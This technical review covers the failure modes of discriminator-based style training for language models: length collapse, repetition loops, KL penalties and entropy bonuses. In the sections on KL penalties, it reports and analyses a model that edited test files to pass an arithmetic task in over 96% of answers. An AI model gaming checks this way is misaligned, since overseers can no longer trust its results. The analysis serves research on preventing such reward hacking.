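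The refitting schedule was meant to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong or outdated. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator was updated once for every five model updates. After that, it was updated only when the model's average reward from the discriminator over the last three steps exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. This happened only 27 times in the remaining 800 steps. Refits can evidently be infrequent if they come when the model begins to outperform the discriminator.

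One rule penalized repeating the same chord more than four times in a row. It didn't prevent the collapse in the run without a discriminator, and a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. The rule also seems to have been unnecessary with a discriminator, since diversity was still 25.1 when Wu and colleagues removed every rule except the penalty for invalid sequences. When they removed that penalty too, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid sequences, even though training still included the discriminator. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity.

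The model started from the supervised version, whose output was still varied, so the experiment shows that a discriminator can prevent a collapse but not that it can restore variety after one. No run used the discriminator as the only reward. Chord sequences are a much narrower domain than prose, and a separate penalty for stopping before the melody ended made length less of a problem.

### When a discriminator prevents collapse and when it causes it

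In both the music and the story experiments, another reward pushed the generator towards a narrow range of outputs. The three-phrase example shows how a discriminator can counteract this. Suppose a judge gives phrase A a reward of 1 and the other phrases 0. Training on the judge alone makes the generator write only A. If the reward also includes the logit from a constantly refitted discriminator, the best shares are proportional to the dataset's shares multiplied by e raised to the judge's reward. That gives 73% A, 16% B and 11% C. A is still more common than in the dataset, but the generator also writes B and C.

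Freezing the discriminator removes this protection. With the logits from the start of the example, A's total reward is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82, B's is 0 and C's is 0.69, so the generator again earns the most reward by writing only A. If the judge's reward for A were 0.8 instead of 1, C would have the highest total and the generator would write only C. In that case, the frozen discriminator would change which phrase the generator repeats, but the output would be no more varied.

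The judge's reward can outweigh even a constantly refitted discriminator. If the judge's reward for A is 5, the best share for A is 99.3%. To counteract repetition, the discriminator's input must also include the feature that is becoming too common.

When the discriminator is the only reward, any collapse must come from the discriminator's delay or errors, the generator's limited ability, or the noise of learning from samples. The risk is greatest when the generator changes a lot between refits of the discriminator, because it can stop producing some alternatives before the discriminator begins to reward them. Starting early also matters, because the discriminator can only preserve variety that the generator still has.

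## How the base model's repetition and length differ

A language model can repeat itself even if it never trained against a discriminator. Many models fall into loops that run until the length cap if the software always picks the most probable next token. These loops make texts longer, whereas in length collapse the model draws the end-of-text token too early. Comparing a trained generator with the models it started from can therefore help show which failures came from the discriminator.

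### How a loop keeps itself going

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Lowering the sampling temperature τ brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, because the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up with 69% and 31%. At temperatures close to zero, the software picks the first token almost every time.

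The early measurements used much smaller models than today's. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a purely pretrained model, continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. This happened in 73.66% of texts generated with greedy decoding, 8.86% of those sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at temperature 0.7, 0.22% of those sampled from the full distribution, and 0.28% of human texts.

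Loops persist because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Holtzman and colleagues found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repeating a sentence even once usually makes another repetition more probable, and that the probability then rises almost steadily with further repetitions until it levels off. The paper suggests that the model learns a shortcut of copying the word that followed an earlier passage when the latest words match that passage.

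Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame next-token training itself. They measured repetition as the share of duplicate word sequences in a text:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (number of all n-word sequences)

Seq-rep-4 is the fraction of a text's four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. A 100-word text contains 97 four-word sequences, so if 54 of them are different, the other 43 are repeats and seq-rep-4 is 0.44. That was about the average for greedy continuations from a model trained on Wikipedia articles, while human continuations averaged 0.006. Further training the model to give a lower probability to words that would complete a repeated sequence reduced its average to 0.137, but its perplexity on human text barely changed, from 25.64 to 25.42. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether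 a model will loop.

*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in generated text across five datasets. SFT on a dataset full of refrains or stock phrases could therefore make the model more likely to loop.

### Loops in current models

Instruction-tuned models still loop, at rates that depend heavily on the task. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) studied 11 such models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose outputs and Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7%. For structured output, such as data records, the rates were 21% and 16%. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of all generations. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models.

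A few tokens can determine whether a loop begins. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) counts outputs in which a short recurring pattern takes up much of the text. For one language model, the rate was 5.9% with sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding. Replacing two tokens near the start of the repetition lowered these rates to 0.7% and 10.8%.

The closest parallel to style imitation comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared student models with their teachers, the stronger models whose texts they were trained on. On competition mathematics problems with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the excess must come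 from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors can cause loops. Suppose that at some point 70% of the teacher's texts contain the correct next step and 30% restate an earlier fact. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, next-token training splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each a probability of 14%. Restating still has a probability of 30%, which makes it the most probable choice, so the student restates every time under greedy decoding. It restates 48% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 30% at a temperature of 1, as in the teacher's texts.

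Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's. In the example, the student takes the correct step only 14% of the time even at a temperature of 1. An SFT model can therefore write too much without repeating any phrase word for word.

### Why loops lengthen texts

A loop ends only when the software draws something other than the next token of the repeated phrase. The end-of-text token is usually improbable in the middle of a phrase, so loops tend to run to the length cap. Chen and Wang generated 1,800 structured texts with DRY, a sampling rule that penalises repeated sequences. Even so, 167 texts looped, and 150 of those 167 reached the cap.

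When a model stops writing depends on the probability it gives the end-of-text token, which it learns in training. The decoding method determines how that probability affects length. If the probability is 2% at every step, sampled texts average 50 tokens, but greedy decoding never stops, because some other token is always more probable. If the probability reaches 60% at the end of the first paragraph, greedy decoding always stops there, while sampling continues 40% of the time. Differences in length are therefore hard to interpret unless all models use the same decoding settings.

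Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and looks for one with a high total probability, can cause early stopping without any change to the model. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, average length fell as the beam width (the number of partial texts kept) grew. At widths of 64 or more, beam search with GPT-2 favoured stopping immediately. Every additional token lowers a text's total probability, much as summing log D penalises length. The narrower beam searches produced text with a perplexity of 1.48, which means each token lowered the log probability by about 0.39 nats on average. If the model gave immediate stopping a probability of only 0.1%, stopping would lower the log probability by 6.9 nats, less than 18 tokens of such text would.

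### How training can bring loops back at ordinary temperature

Reinforcement learning can lower the entropy of the generator's predictions, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. If training doubled every difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, sampling at a temperature of 1 would give each token the same probability as sampling from the original model at 0.5.

A small increase in each token's probability can greatly prolong a loop. Chen and Wang calculate a loop's chance of continuing by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that continue it. If the repeated phrase has ten tokens and the model continues it with a probability of 95% at each one, the model completes another repetition 60% of the time and produces 1.5 more repetitions on average. If training doubles the log-odds of continuing, the probability per token rises to 99.7%. The model then completes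 another repetition 97% of the time and produces 36 more on average, or about 360 tokens.

Common sampling settings can make it impossible to escape a repetition loop. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, so once the loop's next token reaches 90% by itself, no other token can be chosen. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. In their tests with up to 200 repetitions, at least 71% of passages were locked throughout the last ten repetitions with this setting, and none were with full sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 before applying top-p reduces the probability needed to lock a position to 82.3%. A generator that training has sharpened to the same degree would lock just as easily at a temperature of 1.

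Lower entropy doesn't have to lead to loops, because a generator can also become more certain about text that doesn't repeat, and a discriminator that detects loops will give them low scores. But *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) reports a sharp drop in entropy as soon as adversarial training began.

SFT models can loop without this sharpening. Damani and colleagues attribute the loops in their SFT stories to exposure bias. That explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many stories looped or test it separately.

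### Why comparisons need more than one temperature

A drop in entropy can look like an improvement in quality. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model usually makes individual sentences more fluent and the outputs as a whole less varied. If adversarial training has the same effect, a comparison of individual sentences will favour the adversarial model even if it has learned nothing useful.

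Caccia and colleagues showed this on the artificial task from the section on length, where lower scores are better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74 and LeakGAN 7.04. A model trained on next-token prediction scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, but 5.50 at 0.4 and 4.58 at 0.001. At the lowest temperature it wrote the same sequence over and over, which the score didn't reflect.

Researchers use a temperature sweep to compare models' quality at the same level of diversity. They sample each model at many temperatures and plot quality against diversity, which gives a curve for each model instead of a single point. If one model has better quality at every level of diversity, it is the better choice. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much variety the user needs.

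The table shows some of their results on news sentences. A higher BLEU-5 means more overlap with human text, and a higher Self-BLEU-5 means less variety.

| Texts | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Next-token training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Next-token training beat LeakGAN on both measures. SeqGAN's sentences were more varied, but they shared few word sequences with human text. Across the sweep, next-token training gave better quality than every text GAN in the comparison at the same level of diversity.

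Caccia and colleagues built their own text GAN from the most useful parts of earlier ones. They tried 300 combinations of settings for it, six times as many as for next-token training, so next-token training didn't have the advantage of better tuning. The best versions of the GAN used the lowest learning rate and had a long period of next-token training first, so they probably stayed close to the model they started from. The researchers conclude that exposure bias did less harm in these tasks than the difficulties of adversarial training.

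BLEU was again a weak measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that their model's BLEU matched that of human text, its sentences were often incoherent, so they repeated the comparison with scores from separate language models and reached the same conclusion. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found that next-token training did best on measures that combine quality and diversity.

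ScratchGAN's results were more mixed. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues ran their own temperature sweep, ScratchGAN did slightly better than next-token training on a measure of the distance between generated and human sentences. But next-token training seemed to produce more varied text, based on scores from separate language models. Caccia and colleagues cite this work as confirming their conclusion, but it does so only on some measures.

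The temperature used during training also affects how varied a model's outputs are. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 text GANs that differed only in this setting. Those trained at higher temperatures learned to make sharper predictions, so their outputs were less varied at the normal temperature.

### What changed with pretrained models

*TextGAIL* was the strongest early challenge to these results. Wu and colleagues used pretrained models for both the generator and the discriminator. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The discriminator was RoBERTa, which is suited to classifying text, and it compared each generated text with a human one. The baseline was the same GPT-2 model after SFT. They tested the baseline and the TextGAIL generator at a range of temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0.

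TextGAIL had a clearly better trade-off between quality and diversity on image captions, but not on news sentences. It also did better on two tasks with prompts, which were writing a sentence from given words and ending a short story. Human raters compared the two models on all four tasks:

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% |
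| Sentences from given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% |

Only the differences on the two tasks with prompts were statistically significant. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gave a worse signal for news because its sentences were longer, averaging 27 words, compared with about 11 in the other datasets. If so, the gains may not carry over to whole stories.

TextGAIL also reduced repetition somewhat. With beam search, the share of duplicate two-word sequences fell from 65.9% to 60.8% for sentences written from given words and from 76.9% to 74.7% for story endings. The second drop is about as large as the variation between training runs. These shares are surprisingly high for texts of about 11 words, so they may include phrases repeated across different outputs.

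The discriminator doesn't account for all of these gains. At the start of training, 30% of the texts used to update the generator were human-written and had a fixed positive reward, which Wu and colleagues compare to mixing in SFT. Without these texts, perplexity on the word-based task rose from 14.85 to 132.63. TextGAIL therefore shows that a pretrained generator can benefit from combining imitation with adversarial training, but not that the discriminator's reward would have been enough on its own.

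More recent gains over SFT also need to be checked with a temperature sweep. The main story experiment of Damani and colleagues, which uses an 8-billion-parameter model, doesn't include one. A lower temperature might have made the SFT stories more coherent or made their loops worse.

### How to find the cause of a failure

Suppose a team fine-tunes an instruction-tuned model on human stories and then trains it against a discriminator. To find out what went wrong, the team gives all three versions of the model the same 500 prompts and samples four stories per prompt at a temperature of 1. The team turns off top-p and any repetition penalty, since these can create or hide loops, and sets the length cap at 2,000 tokens, well above the longest human story.

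The team then measures five things:

- **Length:** the full distribution, including the share of stories that reach the cap. If half the stories have 40 tokens and half have 760, the mean is an unremarkable 400.
- **Early stopping:** the share of stories that end before 50 tokens. The team also runs each model over the human stories and records the end-of-text token's probability at points where the human author continued.
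- **Repetition within texts:** seq-rep-4, computed on passages of equal length, because longer texts have more opportunities to repeat.
- **Repetition across texts:** Self-BLEU, computed on equal numbers of stories, both for the same prompt and for different prompts.
- **Entropy per token:** the average over each model's own stories and, separately, over the human stories.

Comparing word sequences doesn't show whether the stories share plots or moods, so Damani and colleagues had a language model label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. They measured how evenly each method's stories were spread over the labels and how far the share of stories with each label differed from the share among human stories.

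All the numbers in the next table are invented. The last four rows show different ways in which the trained generator could fail.

| Texts | Median length | End before 50 tokens | seq-rep-4 | Self-BLEU | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 400 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.30 | – |
| Instruction-tuned model | 520 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| SFT model | 430 | 2% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| Trained: stops early | 45 | 55% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 2.3 |
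| Trained: loops | 1,700 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Trained: writes similar stories | 410 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Trained: writes too much | 1,100 | 1% | 0.03 | 0.32 | 2.3 |

If the trained generator stops early and the SFT model doesn't, the change came from the adversarial training. To test the discriminator, the team can cut human stories after the first paragraph and present them as finished. If the cut stories score 0.6 on average and the complete ones 0.4, the discriminator is biased toward short texts. If the complete stories score higher, the cause may instead be the reward formula or a discount on later rewards. The team should use the discriminator from when lengths began to fall, because later refitting may have removed the bias.

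Loops themselves lower entropy, because the next token is almost certain once a phrase has repeated many times. If the looping generator's entropy is 0.8 nats on its own stories but still 2.3 nats on human ones, its predictions are sharp mainly inside the loops. If its entropy is low on both, training has probably sharpened its predictions in general. The team can check this by sampling the SFT model at lower temperatures. If the SFT model produces similar stories with the same amount of repetition at a temperature of 0.6, adversarial training has done little more than sharpen the generator's predictions.

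The discriminator's scores for looping stories can also help identify the cause of the loops. High scores mean that the discriminator rewards the loops directly, while low scores suggest that the loops are a side effect the updates haven't yet removed.

High Self-BLEU with little repetition inside each story points to mode collapse, and comparing checkpoints can then show whether the generator is cycling. Long stories with normal repetition and entropy suggest that the discriminator rewards length. An AUC far below 0.5 would also suggest that the discriminator is out of date.

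Adversarial training doesn't always cause these problems. If seq-rep-4 were already 0.20 after SFT and stayed at 0.20 afterwards, the generator would have inherited its repetition, and the discriminator would have failed to remove it. Small changes may also be noise. With one story for each of the 500 prompts, a 2% early-stopping rate is only ten stories, so a rise to 3% could easily be due to chance.

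## What KL penalties restrain and what they miss

A KL penalty lowers the generator's reward as it diverges from a reference model. Even a weak penalty discourages changes that don't affect the discriminator's score. It prevents a change that raises the score only when the gain is smaller than the penalty coefficient β times the added KL divergence in nats. Stopping early and falling into loops both add little divergence, so the penalty does little to prevent them when the discriminator rewards them.

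### The best generator under a penalty

Write q for the reference model and r(y) for the reward of text y. Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ q)

To find the best generator, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π*(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y)/q(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into J leaves

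J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the divergence in the second is smallest when π = π*, so the reweighted reference model is the optimum. Korbak interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that updates it.

With a KL penalty, the optimal generator multiplies the reference model's odds of one text over another by exp(difference in reward / β). If one text scores 0.01 higher than another, its odds rise by about 11% at β = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.01, and by a factor of 22,000 at β = 0.001. Two texts with equal scores keep their reference odds at any β. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't fix those odds, so the generator can drift towards either text without losing reward.

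The formula also limits how far a text's probability can rise. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, shows that with a reward of 0 or 1 no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as probable as under the reference model. The same limit holds when the reward is the discriminator's score D, which lies between 0 and 1. The limit is a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 10^43 at β = 0.01, which is too large to matter in practice.

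### The three phrases with a penalty

In the earlier example, phrases A, B and C open 50%, 30% and 20% of the dataset's texts, and 60%, 30% and 10% of the generator's. Suppose the initial generator is also the reference model and the reward is the discriminator's logit, log(ρ/π).

With a frozen discriminator, the optimum multiplies each phrase's initial share by (ρ/π)^(1/β). At β = 1, A's share falls from 60% to 50% and C's rises from 10% to 20%, so the generator matches the dataset exactly. This works for any dataset, because q · (ρ/π) equals ρ when the discriminator was trained on texts from q.

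With a constantly refitted discriminator, the reward shrinks as the generator approaches the dataset, while the penalty grows. If training settles, the generator's shares are proportional to ρ^(1/(1+β)) · q^(β/(1+β)), a compromise between the dataset's shares, ρ, and the reference model's, q. The table gives the shares of A, B and C.

| β | Frozen discriminator | Constantly refitted discriminator |
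|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59%, 30%, 11% | 59%, 30%, 11% |
| 1 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 55%, 30%, 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.1%, 0.3%, 99.6% | 51%, 30%, 19% |
| 0.01 | Almost only C | 50%, 30%, 20% |

The best KL penalty weight β depends on whether the discriminator is frozen or refitted during training. A frozen discriminator needs a β near 1, because a weaker penalty lets the generator exaggerate whatever differences the discriminator first learned to detect. A small β is better with a refitted discriminator, because β = 1 stops the generator about halfway to the dataset's style. With either discriminator, a very large β leaves the generator where it started.

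The right β also depends on the form of the reward. Near D = 0.5, the score D rises only a quarter as fast as the logit, so a β of about 0.25 with D as the reward is equivalent to a β of 1 with the logit. For log D, the equivalent is about 0.5. Wiliński and colleagues used log D with β = 0.01, which by this reckoning was roughly 50 times too small for their frozen discriminator, though that value was sensible for the refitted one. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as Chi and colleagues do, weakens the penalty further. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a β of 0.001 acts like 0.0001.

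### What a change in length costs

The KL divergence between two distributions over texts is a sum over tokens, so the penalty is larger for a long departure from the reference model than for a short one. If the generator's wording diverges from the reference model's by 0.05 nats per token, the divergence over a 400-token story is 20 nats. At β = 0.01, this lowers the reward by 0.2.

Stopping early, by contrast, takes a single token. Suppose that after 25 tokens the reference model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 and the generator gives it a probability near 1. Stopping there adds log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 nats to the KL penalty, which lowers the reward by 0.069 at β = 0.01. Tokens that the generator never writes add nothing. If each of the 25 tokens before the stop adds 0.05 nats, the total is about 8 nats, less than half the penalty for the full story. A generator whose new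 style adds to the penalty at every token can therefore reduce the total by writing less.

How often the generator stops there depends on how much better the short text scores. At β = 0.01, a gain of 0.05 raises the share of early stops from 0.1% to 13%, and a gain of 0.10 raises it to 96%. In the illustration from the section on length, 25-token texts scored 0.40 on average and 200-token texts scored 0.12. If every text scored exactly its average, almost all outputs would be short at β = 0.01, while β = 0.1 would keep the share of short outputs to 1.6%. But β = 0.1 would also limit how much style the generator learns. If one way of opening a story scored 0.05 higher than the alternative, its odds would rise only by a factor of 1.6.

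Writing too much can incur just as small a KL penalty. The generator has to continue where the reference model would have stopped, but after that it can write much as the reference model would. In the frozen run of Wiliński and colleagues, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens despite a penalty with β = 0.01.

Based on their published weights, the length terms of the adult discriminator add an estimated 2.4 to the logit over that range, not counting the terms that multiply length by other features. For an answer that starts at D = 0.5, this raises D to 0.91 and the reward, log D, by 0.60.

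The KL divergence due to longer outputs depends on how varied the reference model's lengths are, which the paper doesn't report. If the lengths were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and the generator moved the whole distribution up by 906 tokens, the divergence would be 906² / (2 · 200²) ≈ 10 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would subtract 0.10 from the reward, a sixth of the gain. The penalty would be smaller if the lengths varied more.

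### Experiments that vary β

A literature search found no experiment that varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, while a discriminator supplied the reward for style. The closest comparisons either use another reward or change something besides β. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained language models with a discriminator's logit as the reward, but on reasoning problems. They list ablations of group size, clipping (a limit on the size of each update) and the discriminator's training examples, but not of β.

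The most direct evidence about length comes from work on factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so this reward favours brevity much as an evidence-counting discriminator does. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.001, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers, and its win-rate on a general instruction benchmark fell. At β = 0.003, its answers stayed informative.

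Tripling β was therefore enough to prevent a length collapse, although the formula for the optimum does not predict this. A reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by e^1000 at β = 0.001 and by e^333 at β = 0.003, so the two optima are practically the same. The difference presumably arose during training. Real training stops long before it reaches the optimum, and a stronger penalty slows the drift from the reference model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also ended a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

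The threshold is unlikely to carry over to other settings. The main 8-billion-parameter model was trained at β = 0.001, and its length-controlled win rate fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%. Shorter answers were not always worse. In the biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Unlike a fact checker, a style discriminator can give short texts a lower reward if it is refitted after they become common.

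### A penalty in place of a discriminator

Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could replace the discriminator. After SFT, they trained models on the task reward alone (for stories, the judge's verdict), with the KL coefficient β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01, and compared them with VARL at β = 0.001.

For stories, a stronger KL penalty kept the mix of genres, tones and other features closer to that of human stories, but it also limited the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the model's story. Without a penalty, the win rate rose and the stories moved further from human ones. Even with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, the stories were less like human ones than those from the run with a discriminator, which had a comparable win rate.

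On the arithmetic task, the model cheated by editing the test file in more than 96% of its answers at all three values of β, compared with 1% with the discriminator.

These experiments test whether the penalty can replace a discriminator. They do not show whether it can correct length drift that a discriminator causes, because the runs that varied β had no discriminator. The largest β tested was 0.01, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the human style and reduced task reward further.

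A small KL penalty can still be useful alongside a discriminator. Damani and colleagues kept one in their main story runs because they found that Llama models didn't train stably without it. They left it out of their main arithmetic and bug-fixing runs, which used Qwen models.

### Is the trouble that the penalty works token by token?

Damani and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is weak because it constrains individual tokens, while style and structure are properties of a whole text. An answer that edits the test file can reuse most of the reference model's tokens and local patterns, so its divergence stays low.

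In principle, a KL penalty takes whole texts into account, because the sum of the token divergences, averaged over the generator's own texts, equals the divergence between the generator's and the reference model's distributions over whole texts. But the penalty depends only on how improbable a departure is under the reference model, not on how much it matters. If the reference model edits the test file in 10% of its answers, a generator that always does so incurs a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01, that reduces the reward by only 0.023, although the edit makes the answer worthless.

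The arithmetic task also shows how weak the pull towards the optimum can be. Suppose that on every puzzle the reference model cheats 10% of the time, as the dataset does, and solves the puzzle honestly 20% of the time. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, so at every β the optimum has two honest solutions for each cheating answer. With a small β, almost no answers fail and a third cheat. Now suppose the reference model has the same overall rates, but solves some puzzles every time it doesn't cheat and never solves the others. With a small β, about 80% of answers at the optimum cheat, because cheating is the only way to earn a reward on the puzzles the model can't solve.

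The measured rate was above 96%, more than either case predicts. One likely reason is that editing a test file works the same way on every puzzle, so an update that encourages it on one puzzle encourages it on all of them, whereas honest solutions differ from puzzle to puzzle. The penalty did little to correct this. By the formula for J, cheating in 97% of rewarded answers instead of a third lowers J by only β times 0.94 nats, equivalent to 0.009 of reward at β = 0.01.

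The same reasoning applies to style. If a discriminator can't detect repeated phrases, then among outputs with the same score, the optimum has as much repetition as the reference model. But if updates happen to increase repetition while improving something else, a penalty of this size does little to reverse the increase.

The token-by-token description can be more accurate, depending on how the software applies the penalty. In the GRPO objective that Chen, Asai and colleagues use, the penalty is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. If the software computes this term for each token, the update for a token reflects its own divergence but not the divergence it makes likely later, even if it leads to a hundred unusual tokens.

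Their formula estimates the divergence from a sample as q/π − log(q/π) − 1. The average of this estimate is KL(π ‖ q), as intended, but when training differentiates it directly, the average gradient is that of KL(q ‖ π), with the distributions swapped. In the example where early stopping gains 0.05 and β is 0.01, training then settles at 80% early stops instead of 13%, ignoring any division by length. Two teams that both report β = 0.01 may therefore have quite different protection against length collapse.

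### Which model to use as the reference

The optimal generator is a reweighted version of the reference model, so it keeps the reference model's faults unless faulty outputs receive a lower reward. Suppose 10% of the reference model's stories end in loops. If looping stories receive the same reward as the others, 10% of the optimal generator's stories will loop at any β. If their reward is 0.05 lower, the share falls to 0.07% at β = 0.01 but only to 6% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore preserves the fault along with the rest of the reference model's behavior. The same applies when the reference model ends its stories too early.

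This matters when the reference is an SFT model that already loops, like the one Damani and colleagues trained on stories, because staying close to it is only partly desirable.

The penalty also does little to prevent longer loops when the reference model would continue the loop itself. In the loop example from the previous section, the reference model continued a ten-token phrase with a probability of 95% at each token. If the generator continues with certainty, each repetition adds only 0.5 nats of KL. Twenty more repetitions add 10 nats, which reduces the reward by 0.10 at β = 0.01 and by 0.01 at β = 0.001. Entering the loop may incur a large penalty, but only once, as with stopping early.

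Using the instruction-tuned model as the reference avoids faults that SFT introduced, but increases the penalty for adopting the new style. Suppose the dataset's wording diverges from the instruction-tuned model's by 0.1 nats per token and from the SFT model's by 0.02. For a 400-token story in the dataset's style, the divergence adds up to 40 nats from the first reference and 8 from the second. At β = 0.01, this reduces the reward by 0.4 and 0.08 respectively. Using the SFT model as the reference therefore allows a larger β for the same change in style, which helps if that model's lengths and rate of repetition are already close to the dataset's.

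The experiments of Wiliński and colleagues can't show which reference is better. Each run used its own starting model as the reference, with the same β, so the starting model, the reference and the initial discriminator all changed together. A clean test would use the same starting model and discriminator in every run and change only the reference.

Replacing the reference model with the latest generator during training allows larger changes, but the KL penalty then no longer measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point. With a frozen discriminator, each replacement lets the generator multiply its probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Five rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.2, so phrase C ends up with 86% of the openings instead of the dataset's 20%. If the discriminator is refitted at every replacement, the generator in this idealised example reaches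 the dataset's shares in the first round and stays there.

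## What entropy bonuses and diversity rewards do

An entropy bonus rewards the generator for spreading probability across more tokens. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't favor text that a fluent model would write. A small bonus can preserve variety and discourage early stopping, but a large one leads to incoherent or endless text.

### Where the entropy term comes from

With an entropy bonus, training maximises

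J(π) = E[ R(y) ] + α · H(π)

where α is the weight of the bonus. Ho and Ermon took the term from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour. It assumes that an expert chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the option's reward, so worse options still occur sometimes. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that this allows for noise and mistakes in the examples. On the one control task where Ho and Ermon used the term, a weight of 0.001 brought a slight improvement.

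A KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus:

β · KL(π ‖ q) = −β · H(π) − β · E[ log q(y) ]

Subtracting this penalty from the reward adds an entropy bonus of weight β and a term, β · log q(y), that is higher for text more probable under the reference model. An entropy bonus alone lacks this term, so it pushes texts with equal scores towards equal probabilities, however improbable they are under the reference model.

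In the three-phrase example, with the frozen discriminator's logit as the reward, a KL penalty with β = 1 gives exactly the dataset's shares of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C. An entropy bonus with α = 1 gives 22% A, 26% B and 52% C. The bonus prevents the collapse onto C, but C is still far too common.

A constantly refitted discriminator doesn't need the bonus in the ideal case, because the average of its logit already includes the entropy:

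E[ log( ρ(y)/π(y) ) ] = E[ log ρ(y) ] + H(π)

This built-in bonus has a weight of 1, the weight at which the best generator matches the dataset. An extra bonus of weight α makes the best generator's distribution proportional to ρ^(1/(1+α)), which is flatter than the dataset's distribution ρ.

### How a large bonus produces incoherent text

The next table applies this formula to a single word. In the dataset, "The old man opened the" continues with "door", "letter" or "window" 99% of the time. The other 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, most of which make little sense here, share the remaining 1% equally.

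| Next word | No extra bonus | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 60% | 56% | 23% | 3% |
| letter | 25% | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| window | 14% | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Any other token | 1% | 4% | 55% | 93% |

At α = 0.1, the probabilities of the three sensible words are slightly more even, but the total probability of all other tokens has almost quadrupled. If every position were like this one, a 200-token text would contain about seven of these other tokens instead of two, and each one can make the words that follow it less sensible.

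The size of the vocabulary causes most of the damage. If only five other tokens shared the 1%, they would get 5% at α = 0.5 instead of 55%. This helps explain why a bonus that works in a control task with a few actions can fail in a language model.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports such a failure in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.05 destabilised training and could drive the model to a uniform distribution over tokens, while a small weight barely increased exploration. The paper also argues that the problem gets worse as texts get longer.

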